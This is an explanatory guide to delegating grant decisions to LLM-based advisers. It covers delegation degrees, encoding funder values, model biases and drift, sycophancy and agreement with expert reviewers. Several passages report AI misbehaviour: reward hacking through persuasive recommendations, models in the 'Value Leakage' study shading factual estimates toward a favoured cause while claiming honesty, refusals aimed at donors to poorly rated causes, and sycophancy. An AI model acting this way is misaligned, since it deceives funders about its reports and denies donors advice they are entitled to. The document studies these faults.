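# Delegating philanthropic decisions to AI advisers

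## How grants are made and what can be handed to an AI

In philanthropy, an AI adviser is an AI system that informs, recommends or makes grant decisions for a funder, which may be a foundation, a public research agency, a company or a single donor. Most AI advisers run on a large language model (LLM), a system that learns statistical patterns from large amounts of text and can then read documents and follow instructions in ordinary language.

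Smith Arrillaga (2026) writes in *We’re researchers tracking the nonprofit crisis. Philanthropy’s response is not enough* that foundations hold $1.8 trillion in assets. US law generally requires a private foundation to pay out about 5% of its net investment assets each year. Few pay out much more, and Sato (2026) reports in *Foundation giving is up—but what about the payout rate?* that the median payout has stayed at 5% for five years. A typical foundation therefore has to give away a fixed sum each year with a small staff.

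### One grant round, stage by stage

Suppose a foundation has $3 million to spend this year on reducing lead poisoning in children. It will receive 300 applications and can fund 20.

The board first has to decide which children it wants to help, in which countries, and whether it prefers a safe programme with modest results or one that will probably fail but could achieve much more. An AI adviser can do much of the background reading. *Funding by Algorithm*, a handbook for research funders, describes how software that sorts publications by topic can show a funder which subjects and research groups are missing from its existing grants. Whether a gap deserves money depends on what the board cares about, and somebody has to put this into words or numbers before an AI can apply it.

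The foundation then looks for applicants, through an open call or by inviting organisations it already knows. An AI adviser could search charity registers for groups the staff have never heard of, or answer applicants' questions before they start writing. Next, the foundation checks eligibility, which is mostly a matter of fact, such as whether the applicant is a registered charity, works in the right country and is the right size. The OpenAI Foundation's People-First AI Fund, for example, accepts only US organisations with annual budgets between $500,000 and $10 million (Vota, 2026, *A Tsunami of AI Philanthropy Money Is Coming. Are You Ready?*). Software can check a rule like that, and Wagh and Hanna, in *The Future of Grant Making*, found AI tools most reliable on objective criteria.

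If 240 applications pass, nobody will read them all closely, so the staff do triage, an early sorting that decides which ones get a full review. An AI can save the most reading at this stage, but its mistakes here are also the hardest to find. The foundation will probably learn within a few years if it has funded a bad project, but it hears nothing more about a good one it turned away at triage, and its records show no error.

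Reviewers then score the remaining applications, usually with a rubric that sets out the criteria and scale for the round. For example, they might give one to five for the strength of the evidence and one to five for the cost per child reached. An LLM can apply the same rubric, or compare applications two at a time and pick the stronger. It can also do more minor jobs, such as matching applications to suitable experts or flagging a reviewer whose marks are very different from everyone else's. Even these jobs can skew the result. *Funding by Algorithm* warns that automated matching may favour reviewers from common disciplines, because the training data contain more about them.

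Before it commits money, the foundation does due diligence by reading the applicant's accounts, checking its legal standing and asking others about it. Much of this involves reading documents, which suits an LLM. But an adviser that sees only the applicant's own papers will miss whatever the applicant left out, which a phone call to a former partner might reveal.

After scoring the applications, the foundation still has to decide how to divide its $3 million budget. It could fund applicants from the top of the list until the money runs out, give more applicants part of what they asked for, or reserve some money for a country with a lot of lead but weak applications. Each rule produces different grants from the same scores. The allocator is the person, committee, formula or AI that finally divides the money.

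Payment follows, often in instalments that depend on progress. In the most automated arrangement that *Funding by Algorithm* describes, staff step in only where the system cannot verify that a grantee has kept to its contract. Finally, the grantees report and the foundation tries to learn from the results. An AI adviser can read every report and trace publications, patents and news coverage back to a grant. But the handbook is cautious about predicting social impact from past projects, since impact often depends on the eventual users and on several projects together. Our foundation will also have reports from 20 grantees and nothing from the 280 applicants it refused, so a model that learns from these files will mainly pick up the foundation's past choices.

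### Five degrees of delegation

At any of these stages a funder can give the AI adviser more or less power. It helps to separate five degrees.

1. Gathering information. The AI collects facts and a person judges them. Grant Guardian, a free tool from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, helps programme officers (the staff who handle grants) assess the finances of prospective grantees. Officers at nearly 200 grant makers were using it by June 2025, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Foundations Are Using AI to Vet Grantees* (2025).
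2. Recommending. The AI ranks or scores, and a person decides. In Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding*, a university-based funder describes a tournament in which an AI made over a thousand head-to-head comparisons between proposals, ranked them and explained each choice. People still review every proposal.
3. Deciding subject to veto. The AI's decision stands unless somebody overturns it. The Spanish "la Caixa" Foundation comes close to this in its triage, where models mark research proposals for early rejection and human experts can reinstate them.
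4. Deciding within a budget. People fix the sum and the purpose, and the AI divides it. Deep Funding, an experiment in paying for open-source software, works roughly this way, with a human jury checking a sample of the judgements.
5. Deciding and paying. The AI picks the recipient and sends the money, as agents do on a small platform called zooidfund.

In practice, the second degree can work like the third. If an AI ranks 240 applications and the staff only have time to read the top 50, the AI has in effect rejected the other 190, even if the foundation's policy calls the ranking advice. A funder can also mix degrees within one round, for instance by letting software decide eligibility but only supply facts to the committee that divides the budget.

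### Why funders are interested

The most obvious reason is the number of applications per award. Stanford Impact Labs puts it at 5, 25 or sometimes more than 100. Naddaf (2025) reported in *Nature* that applications to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's central research funder, have almost doubled since 2017–18, while the success rate has dropped from 36% (roughly three applications per award) to 19% (more than five).

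AI seems to be increasing the number of grant applications. In the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How AI Can Help You Find and Win More Grants*, one grant seeker said that AI had cut his organisation's cost of applying by perhaps half, and predicted that funders would use AI to filter out the extra applications. AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps by searching the web, reading documents and running other software, could cut the cost much further. The neuroscientist Geraint Rees said in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* that "the marginal cost of producing an application falls to zero".

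Rees and James Wilsdon, who directs the Research on Research Institute, gathered figures from 12 research funders. Applications in 2025 were on average 57% above their 2022 level, and bids for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships had risen by 142%, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). ChatGPT appeared in 2022, which suggests AI may have contributed, but Rees and Wilsdon say they cannot yet tell how much of the increase it caused. Other factors also raise demand for grants. In a 2025 survey, 87% of foundations reported more demand for funding since January, which The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Are Funders Doing Enough to Help Beleaguered Nonprofits?* (2025) links to federal cuts and political pressure on progressive groups.

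The applications are changing in kind as well as number. Rees and Wilsdon found that 5% fell below the quality threshold in 2025, down from 20% in 2018. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) reports on a study of 5,700 confidential proposals and 131,000 awards at two US science agencies, which linked LLM use to less original ideas. If every application reads well and many resemble one another, an AI adviser that judges the text has less basis for choosing between them, as does a human panel. Rees and Wilsdon suggest that funders look beyond the proposal to the team and its record, with AI helping to compare candidates. This is reasonable, though it would presumably favour people who already have a record.

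Expert time is also scarce. The Stanford tournament took two days and cost about $200, compared with roughly $3,000 for the usual first screening. It also gave staff the kind of detailed comments they normally get only from subject specialists, four months earlier than usual. That may matter more than the $2,800 saving, which would not change many funders' minds.

Philanthropy may also receive a great deal of new money. At OpenAI's August 2026 valuation of $852 billion, the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in the company is worth about $220 billion. The eight co-founders of Anthropic, a rival AI company, have pledged 80% of their wealth, which Vota puts at roughly $106 billion. Together, these sums equal about 18% of the assets foundations hold today. Vota calculates that a 5% annual payout from these two pools and the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife would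 come to about $17 billion. By comparison, the Gates Foundation's record annual budget is $9 billion.

These are paper fortunes, and most of the money does not have to be given away that fast. The 5% rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation or the Anthropic founders, and the OpenAI Foundation planned to give at least $1 billion in 2026, under half a per cent of its stake. Still, it is easy to underestimate how much reading funders would have to do. Nearly 3,000 organisations applied to the People-First AI Fund, which gave $40.5 million to 208 of them in its first wave, about $195,000 each. To give away $17 billion a year in grants of that size, funders would have to make some 87,000 grants and, at fourteen applicants per grant, read about 1.2 million applications.

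Nobody will do quite that, because large funders make larger grants. They can also delegate to people. In July 2026, the grant maker Coefficient Giving raised its planned 2026 giving on the recommendations of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, from $175 million to $1 billion. An AI adviser competes with outside evaluators like GiveWell as well as with a foundation's own staff.

### How far foundations have gone

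Surveys of AI use among foundations give figures from 1% to 81% because they ask about different things. The highest figure comes from a 2024 survey by the Technology Association of Grantmakers, which found that 81% of foundations used AI to some degree but only 30% had a policy for it, according to Foundation Source's *Grantmaking Organizations Survey*. In *AI With Purpose* (Smith Arrillaga, Grundhoefer and Im, 2025), almost two-thirds of 215 foundation leaders surveyed in spring 2025 said their organisation used AI. Those organisations used it mainly for internal productivity (78%) and for communications such as emails and meeting summaries (70%).

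Mika (2025), in *Will AI soon be reviewing your grant applications?*, reports that 97% of 529 US foundations did not use generative AI to screen applicants or help decide whom to fund. Only 1%, or about five foundations, did. The one current user who left a comment described grant summaries and reports on trends, which is closer to assistance than to delegating a decision. When asked about the next few years, 3% of foundations expected to use AI this way, 19% answered "maybe" and 12% did not know. One respondent called the idea "deplorable and morally bankrupt", while another was exploring AI for scoring the objective parts of applications.

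Mika's figures are a year old, and AI has improved a great deal since, so 1% may well be too low for late 2026. But more recent accounts do not suggest rapid adoption. *Using Artificial Intelligence in the Grantmaking Process*, a primer by Zable, Chafetz and Verhulst that draws on research from the second half of 2025, describes foundations as beginning to experiment, with human judgement at each step. According to *AI in Grantmaking*, staff at the Hilton Foundation were testing tools on large data sets and hoped eventually to find trends across grantee reports.

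Research funders have tested more uses of AI, but *Funding by Algorithm* finds that AI in project selection mostly prepares and supports peer review. DORA's *Navigating AI in funding* (2026) notes that most funders forbid reviewers to put any part of an application into an AI system, to protect confidentiality, though funders themselves use AI to transcribe and summarise meetings. UKRI's experiments go further than most. The Research on Research Institute's *AI in Funding* lists UKRI projects that test AI for rejecting applications at the outset, reviewing them, and reviewing the reviews.

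AI advisers could also serve individual donors, who have no programme officers to consult. The Gates Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Accelerate Charitable Giving*, a 2026 call for proposals, offers up to $150,000 per project for up to a year. It invites tools that match donors to causes, make the practical side of giving easier, or make charities' data readable by AI systems. One example would let AI agents donate to nonprofits directly, which could reach the fifth degree of delegation. The call's stated aim is to help donors "give more and give sooner". Applicants must measure changes in, for example, donor behaviour or confidence, but a tool could do well on those measures and still send money to mediocre charities.

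### The funder as principal

A funder who relies on an adviser faces what economists call the principal–agent problem. A principal, such as a patient or a shareholder, has an agent act for her. The agent knows things she does not, which is usually why she needs him, and his goals may differ from hers. She therefore cannot easily tell good service from bad.

Since long before AI, foundation boards have relied on programme officers, who rely on what applicants tell them. Applicants need the money, so they have a reason to hide their difficulties. The Center for Effective Philanthropy surveyed 328 heads of nonprofits for *Evolving Foundation Responses to a Sector in Crisis* (2026), and only a minority believed they could be completely honest with their foundation funders about their difficulties. Among those who held back, the most common reasons were fear of a funding cut and a lack of opportunities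 for honest talk.

An AI adviser adds a link to this chain. It mostly reads what applicants write, so it depends on their version of events. It has no salary to protect and no friends among the applicants, which removes some common conflicts of interest, but its developer is a company with its own interests. An AI can also pursue the wrong aim without anyone intending it, because its behaviour comes from its training and instructions, and either may be a poor match for what the funder wants.

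An AI adviser gives the funder some checks that she would not have with a human expert. She can run the same application twice, or change only the applicant's name, and see whether the score differs. But one model may judge the whole pool, in which case a prejudice that would have affected ten applicants under a single human reviewer would affect all 300.

Scores are subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the lead-poisoning foundation awards a point for naming a measurable outcome, every applicant will soon name one, and the point will no longer distinguish the careful planners. The corresponding fault in AI is reward hacking, in which a system raises its score or training signal without achieving what the signal was meant to measure. If developers reward an AI adviser each time the staff accept its recommendation, it may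 learn to write persuasive recommendations instead of finding good grants.

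## Telling an AI what the funder values

The board of the lead-poisoning foundation may agree to help the children in greatest need but disagree about whether these are the most heavily poisoned, the poorest, or the ones no other funder reaches. A new programme officer would probably ask which the board meant, but an LLM will usually score the applications without asking, and its training will determine whatever its instructions don't specify.

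A funder can convey its values to an AI system by writing a rubric, letting the system learn from past decisions, having it imitate a particular grantmaker, or setting out a formula.

### Four methods and their weaknesses

Staff can read, debate and correct a written rubric, but words are vague. "Strong evidence" could mean a randomised trial or ten years of field experience, and the model will apply one meaning without anybody noticing which. Graev, an AI tool that gives applicants feedback on draft proposals, checks them for a theory of change (an account of how the planned work leads to the result) and a rough cost estimate. According to *Addressing a grant evaluation bottleneck in EA with an AI*, capable first-time applicants, especially those from poorer countries, struggle with these requirements. So a rubric may partly measure how well an applicant knows the funder's jargon.

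A system can learn from past decisions by comparing the applications a foundation funded with those it rejected. It can pick up preferences that the staff never wrote down. But the files often don't record the reasons for a decision, so an application rejected for suspicious accounts carries the same label as one rejected because the money had run out. And if the board has changed its mind since, the files still reflect its old view.

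An LLM can imitate a named grantmaker if its training data or instructions contain enough of that person's writing. The imitation captures the person's whole outlook, including hunches that would never make it into a rubric. But published writing is a poor record of how someone makes decisions, because it leaves out phone calls, confidential references and any change of mind since publication. A good imitation also sounds like the person, so its mistakes are easy to miss.

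A formula needs a number for each outcome and a set of moral weights for how much each outcome matters relative to the others. The foundation might decide that preventing one severe case of lead poisoning is worth as much as preventing ten mild ones. Anyone can then check the calculation and see how a different weight would change the result. But a formula leaves out anything without a number, and it gives an exact answer even when the weights are guesses.

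### Manival, step by step

Manival evaluates projects by combining a rubric with imitation. Manifund, a website where donors fund proposed projects, released it in June 2025 after a couple of weeks' work. *Announcing Manival* (Nottingham, 2025) explains the method.

The user first chooses the fields that matter to her, such as the project leads' expertise or the strength of the theory of change. For each field, an AI tool searches the web and returns a score and the reasons for it. A second LLM combines these results into an overall score from 0 to 10.

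Each user can save her own configuration of fields and instructions. Nottingham's colleague Austin cares a lot about the quality of the team, while Nottingham wants to know what the team would otherwise do with its time. A configuration can also include a warning sign, such as Austin's example of a project that a large funder supported two years earlier but has now declined to fund again, which might mean that the funder knows something bad about it.

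A user can also simulate another grantmaker. The announcement includes a simulation of how Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written widely on AI risk, might think about a project. Nottingham warns that simulated scores may differ from the real person's views, and expects Manival to be useful mostly for flagging promising projects, not as something to defer to.

One early user, tlevin, tried it on an applicant he already knew and was surprised by the low score. Austin's configuration had taken off a lot of points for a lack of information about the team's background, even though there was plenty.

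It isn't clear whether the search missed the information or the second LLM lost it. Either way, the system had Austin's values right and still produced a bad score, and the more weight he put on the team, the more the mistake affected the score. tlevin caught it only because he knew the applicant, and a funder with 240 applications won't know most of her applicants. She could at least have the system report "not found" separately from "found and weak", and send the "not found" cases to a person.

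### Three weightings, three winners

Suppose now that the facts are right and everybody agrees on the scores. The foundation scores three projects from 0 to 10 on reach (how many children the project helps), depth of benefit (how much it helps each child) and neglectedness (how little other funders are doing). Project A gets 9, 3 and 4, project B gets 4, 8 and 6, and project C gets 5, 5 and 9.

To get a total, the foundation multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results. If reach has a weight of 0.6 and the other two have 0.2 each, A's total is 0.6 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.8.

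| Weights for reach, depth, neglectedness | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 5.8 | A |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 5.8 | B |
| Equal | 5.33 | 6.00 | 6.33 | C |

Any of the three projects can win, depending on the weights, and further research into the projects would not settle which one should. Equal weights are as much a choice as the others, even if they may look neutral, and here they determine which project gets the grant.

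The foundation also has to choose whether to add the scores or multiply them. A project's total good is closer to the number of children it reaches multiplied by the benefit to each. If the foundation multiplies reach by depth, B comes first with 32, against 27 for A and 25 for C. Multiplying real quantities would be better still, since a 9 for reach might stand for a hundred times as many children as a 3.

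The example also shows why past decisions are a weak guide to values. If the files show only that the board picked A, weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 would explain the choice, but so would 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Suppose two new projects arrive, D with scores of 5, 8 and 3, and E with 6, 4 and 7. The first set of weights favours E by 5.8 to 5.2, and the second favours D by 6.0 to 5.3. A system trained on the files has to pick one of these explanations, and more files would narrow the range only if they included close calls that the possible weights would decide differently.

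### What models favour when nobody tells them

A funder who doesn't tell an AI adviser what she values gets the model's defaults. In May 2026 a member of an online forum for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others, asked ten configurations of leading models where they would donate if they had money. Five answered on effective altruist principles, and two of those five named effective altruism. Another two drew on the movement's frameworks or organisations, and the remaining three still ranked effective global health charities first or second.

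The result depended on the wording more than the author had expected. When his mother, who gives mainly to local and Catholic charities, put the question in her own words to the free versions of three chatbots, the answers leaned less towards effective altruism. Another member wrote a message from a parent who had just taken a child to hospital and wanted to help others, and found no trace of it in Gemini's replies. He suggested that most writing about giving in general, rather than to a particular cause, comes from the effective altruism movement, so the models may just be repeating the most common answer. This seems plausible. *Answer engine optimisation*, which reports on searches from January 2026, likewise found that GiveWell and the Against Malaria Foundation came up reliably when the question was about the best charities in the world, but less reliably when it was "how do I help more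 people".

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) is a controlled study that asked five frontier models which of two possible recipients had the more positive impact on the world. It used pairs drawn from 72 recipients, whose type it does not disclose. In separate conversations, a user who had won $1,000 in a lottery asked which of the two to give it to. The rank correlation between the two sets of results, which measures how closely two lists match in order on a scale from -1 to 1, was between 0.94 and 0.98. When the user had $100,000 to divide among 36 recipients, the correlation was between 0.80 and 0.91.

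The high correlations are not alarming in themselves, since it would be odd for a model to recommend giving to a recipient that it rated as doing little good. But the user had never said what she valued, and the models supplied a consistent ranking of their own. They also refused to give advice more often when they rated the recipients poorly. A donor who asks about a cause the models rate poorly may therefore be told only that giving is a personal decision, and never learn that a donor with a higher-rated cause got an answer.

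Models favour some people in need over others, just as they favour some charities. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models requests for help with rent, medical bills or education, and had them rate each request, rank several together, or divide $10,000 among them. On average, people whose trouble had an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more than people who had brought it on themselves, who in turn received $691 more than people with a stigmatised cause such as drinking. Within this last group, people who said they were in treatment received $795 more than those who didn't mention it. Surveys find the same pattern in the public's views about who deserves welfare. A foundation that funds addiction services would presumably want different priorities, and would have to tell the model what they are.

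Differences by race were much smaller, but they depended on the format. When the models rated requests one at a time, they slightly favoured Black, Hispanic and Asian claimants over white ones. When they ranked requests side by side, they placed Asian claimants slightly lower. If the requests were identical apart from the names, most models split the money equally almost every time. When the stories also differed, making the comparison less obvious, the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. A funder who tests her adviser only by swapping names may therefore underestimate the racial gap in how it treats real applications.

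*Utility Engineering* (2025) estimates the moral weights implied by a model's choices between pairs of outcomes. It represents the value the model places on N units of a good as a ln(N) + b, with the constants a and b fitted to those choices for each good. Setting the values of two goods equal gives an exchange rate, such as how many lives in one country the model values as much as ten in another. By this method, GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan.

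A model's exchange rates between outcomes can change with the task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make the same kinds of choice as part of different tasks, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The broad order of outcomes held up, but the exchange rates shifted by a median factor of 2.47. With a shift of that size, a model that valued two lives equally while writing one text might value one of them about two and a half times as much as the other while writing the next. An adviser that drafts a memo for the board may likewise weigh outcomes differently from one that fills in a scoring sheet, even if both run on the same model.

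A model's values can also affect its factual estimates. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for estimates that are hard to check, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that she had a bet with a friend, and that money would go to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. A model unaffected by the bet would land on the good side half the time. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro landed there about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58%. Gemini often admitted in its reasoning that the bet had influenced it. The Claude models tended to insist that their estimate was honest while they adjusted it until it fell on the good side.

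The bet is artificial, but grant evaluation involves many estimates that are hard to check. If an adviser rates a project's cause highly, it may also overestimate how many children the project will reach, and even a formula with perfect weights would carry that error into the final score. With equal weights in the example above, adding two points to any one of B's scores would put it ahead of C.

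### Whether instructions override the defaults

Models follow clear instructions about values fairly well. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used ten basic values from psychology, including security, tradition, power and universalism (concern for the welfare of all people and nature). They told two models to let a single value govern every decision. The chosen value ranked first in all 20 cases, even when the model had previously ranked it last. In a wider test of ten models, asking a model to argue as someone on one side of a conflict moved its answers in the expected direction in 93 of 100 cases.

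Instructions also affect how generous a model is. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), a model that could share money with another player gave away 49.1% when the prompt described it as generous and 22.1% when described as selfish.

However, *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) concludes from earlier research that models often keep to their trained manner as helpful assistants when it conflicts with a user's wishes. When Zhang and colleagues invited ten models to criticise a value, all ten readily gave up achievement, tradition and several others, but none turned against universalism. A community foundation that deliberately puts its own town first may want to check that its adviser actually follows that priority.

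Few funders want a single value to govern everything. The foundation's instruction would be more like "60% reach, 20% depth, 20% neglectedness", and these experiments do not show that a model can keep to such proportions across 240 applications. Slama and colleagues left the question of whether explicit instructions override the preferences they measured to future work. Until someone tests this, it is safer to have the LLM score each criterion separately and do the weighting in a spreadsheet.

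Asking the adviser what it values is a weak check. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) reports a gap between models' self-reported altruism and their choices when they must pick one of two options. Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they moved from a questionnaire to concrete dilemmas. Universalism fell in eight of the ten models, while benevolence, which here means care for the people closest to you, rose in all ten.

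A funder does better to give the adviser test cases. *Story Imprinting* (2026), a study of how models absorb traits from fictional characters, used 24 pairs of fictional charities, one focused on present needs and the other on large future risks, without naming either position. It presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results, because models can favour whichever option comes first. A funder could write a similar number of pairs around the trade-offs her board cares about, record what the board would pick, and see how often the adviser agrees with and without her instructions.

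### One objective or several

The case for a single explicit objective is stronger with an AI adviser than with human staff. Committee members can leave their priorities vague and still reach sensible decisions because they know roughly what the foundation is for. An LLM given vague priorities will apply its defaults, which change with the format and the task. A formula applies the same standard to every applicant, and trustees can argue about its weights before they know which applicants will gain from them.

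Some trustees do not think values trade off at a fixed rate. They might believe, for instance, that a foundation should never leave out the worst-off children, however many others it could help for the same money. A weighted sum of values cannot express this belief, although the foundation could add a rule that sets aside part of the budget for those children.

If a funder avoids a formula because it is too rigid and leaves the trade-off to the model's judgement, she may still end up with a rigid rule that she did not write. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared how people and LLMs choose which patient should receive a donated kidney. The models combined the relevant considerations less flexibly than people did, and in controversial cases they often chose differently from most people.

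A foundation can also keep several sets of values and score the projects under each. Suppose three trustees each hold a different weighting from the table. If they vote on the projects in pairs, C beats both A and B by two votes to one. If they average their totals, B wins by 6.00 to 5.98. If each trustee instead allocates a third of the budget, all three projects get something. The trustees therefore have to agree on a procedure even if they never agree on values, and it would be wise to do this before they see the totals.

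Manival's personal configurations are well suited to comparing results under different weightings, and Deep Funding goes further by inferring weights from a jury's pairwise comparisons. For most foundations, running a few weightings is probably worth the small extra effort. Projects that do well under all of them need little debate, so the trustees can spend their time on those whose rankings change with the weights.

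### When the model changes

These tests cover only one version of one model. Developers replace their models every few months, and the models' values change along with their abilities. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) tracked three model families across several generations and found that their value profiles shifted. It also found that the training that turns a raw model into an assistant pushed different models' values in different directions.

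A developer may change the model a funder already uses without her knowing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test.

Asking for a fixed version helps, but it may not be enough. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) used a version that was supposed to stay the same, yet found that one part of the model's bias in yes-or-no moral questions halved within seven weeks. The paper found no notice from the provider and could not determine what caused the change. A funder who needs stability can keep and run her own copy of a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are public. She would give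 up some quality, since the strongest models are not available in this form.

To detect a change, she first has to know how often the model's answers vary when nothing has changed. In the same study, Claude models gave the same answer to identical prompts two to four weeks apart in 97.5% to 98.8% of cases, while a GPT model did so in only 85.6% over a few days. If these rates held for verdicts on 240 applications, between three and six would change with the Claude models and about 35 with the GPT model, even without an update. The foundation could keep a fixed set of old and invented applications, run them several times when it first approves an adviser, and run them again before every round. It should also score each round in one go, because an update halfway through could mean that later applicants are judged by a different standard.

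### Advisers that agree with the donor

An AI adviser left to its defaults may follow its own values instead of the donor's. It can also make the opposite mistake, which researchers call sycophancy, and tell donors that whatever they already favour is a good idea.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, measured the effects of AI sycophancy on 1,500 people, who each made ten of thirty possible decisions. Some of these were about giving, such as how much of $3 to pass on to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and in some rounds they then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had not talked to a chatbot. Most of the 249 researchers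 surveyed had expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

This is probably because even a flattering adviser passes on some useful information, and people discount the flattery. When the researchers told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the effect shrank, though people still did not move further apart than they would have without advice. This is encouraging, but the stakes were a few dollars and the conversations lasted about three minutes. A donor who has supported the same charity for twenty years may be harder to persuade.

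It is less clear whether the market will reward flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. But in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people had more trust in a sycophantic model's competence and morals. Perhaps people like an adviser to agree with them only up to a point, and today's models are already close to that point.

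Donors' satisfaction with advice is a poor guide to its quality. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated AI advice well above human advice (3.72 against 2.63) but also found the AI more sycophantic. Neither kind of advice changed what they did when money was at stake.

A donor can test her adviser by submitting the same application twice, once with a note that she is inclined to fund it and once with a note that she is inclined to refuse. The adviser may reasonably consider her values when it makes a recommendation, but her inclination doesn't change how many children the project will reach. If the adviser's estimate of that number changes with the note, it is adjusting the estimate to please her.

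## Scoring applications and comparing the scores with experts

Once the lead-poisoning foundation has a rubric and a model, it has to rank its 240 applications. It will also want to know how closely the ranking matches the one its own experts would have made. Most tests of how closely models match experts come from research funding, where reviewers usually give numerical scores that researchers can compare with a model's.

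### From a file to a rank

*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test, in which six models scored 2,267 applications to two UKRI research councils. The test's procedure is a good guide to how such scoring works.

Software first extracts the text from each file, and it can make mistakes. Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, worked with scanned applications, and their text-recognition software made many errors in chemical formulae. They corrected the errors by hand and left out the figures. A funder with 240 applications is unlikely to check each one, so an applicant may look careless because the software turned their budget table into a string of loose numbers.

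The model then receives the text together with the rubric. Thelwall and colleagues took their criteria from UKRI's website and described each point on a scale from 1 (poor) to 6 (exceptional). They asked the model to write an assessment before giving a score. The order matters because an LLM writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on what it has already written, so an assessment written after the score can only justify it.

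An LLM's answers vary from run to run, so the researchers submitted each application to each model up to ten times, combining five wordings of the request with a short and a long version of the instructions, and averaged the scores. Four scores of 4 and one of 5 average 4.2, which suggests a slightly better application than one that scores 4 every time. But averaging only removes errors that vary between runs. If a model undervalues fieldwork every time, applications that rely on fieldwork will still score too low.

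The last step is to convert the averages into ranks, because LLMs' raw scores are high and close together. In one engineering call with 709 applications, reviewers' scores averaged 4.34 with a standard deviation of 0.87. Scores from the best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, averaged 4.73 with a standard deviation of 0.31. If both sets of scores were roughly bell-shaped, about a third of the applications would fall below a pass mark of 4 on the reviewers' scores, compared with about 1% on the model's.

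Sandström and Thelwall observe that LLMs tend to settle on one high score instead of following the descriptions of the scale. There are probably several reasons. Applicants write to persuade, and the model scores each application without others to compare it with. Its training as a helpful assistant may also make it less likely to give low marks. When the right score is uncertain, a typical one is a safe guess. Averaging repeated runs narrows the spread further because unusually high and low scores cancel out.

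Ranking the applications solves the problem of the pass mark, but the scores are still bunched together. With a standard deviation of 0.31, a tenth of a point in the middle of the foundation's list would cover about 30 of its 240 applications, so a tiny error in a score can move an applicant many places. Ranks also hide the overall standard, because some application will come first even if none deserves a grant.

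### How closely models and experts agree

All of these studies compare two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of applications and d is the difference between an application's two ranks. Suppose the experts rank five applications from first to fifth, and the AI places those same applications second, fourth, first, fifth and third. The differences are 1, 2, 2, 1 and 2, their squares add up to 14, and ρ is 1 − 84/120 = 0.3. The two rankings agree on which is better in six of the ten possible pairs, when coin tosses would agree on about five.

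Gemma 3 27B's results were a little weaker. Two groups of experts had scored the UK applications: outside reviewers, who each judged individual proposals, and funding panel members, who judged many proposals from the shortlist.

| Rank correlation | Reviewers | Panel members |
|---|---|---|
| Model with the experts' average score | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Model with one expert | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| One expert with another | 0.24 | 0.38 |

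The model agrees with a single reviewer slightly less than another reviewer does (0.19 against 0.24). Its higher figure of 0.26 measures agreement with the average of several reviewers' scores, which varies less by chance than a single reviewer's score. Comparing 0.26 with 0.24 therefore doesn't show that the model beats a human reviewer.

The model did much worse when its scores were compared with the panel's. Panel members had seen the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, which probably explains part of their agreement with one another. They also scored only shortlisted proposals, which are harder to rank because they are all fairly good. Still, the panel column is the relevant one for a funder who wants help with the final choice, and it shows that the model offers little help there.

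These results are best read as a low estimate of what AI can do, because the test conditions limited the model. UKRI supplied only the parts of each application that described the project's vision and approach, so the model had little information for judging the team and the budget. The researchers also had to work in a secure environment without internet access, so they used small and medium-sized open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

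Sandström and Thelwall's Swedish study had six medium-sized open-weight models score a smaller and older set of applications, 142 for medical fellowships from 1994, which Swedish law makes public. The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.22 with the experts' scores. The highest correlation was 0.33, again from Gemma 3 27B, when it read only the title and summary. With the full text, its correlation was 0.24. Two expert panels independently scored 26 of the applications, and their scores correlated at 0.62, although with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8.

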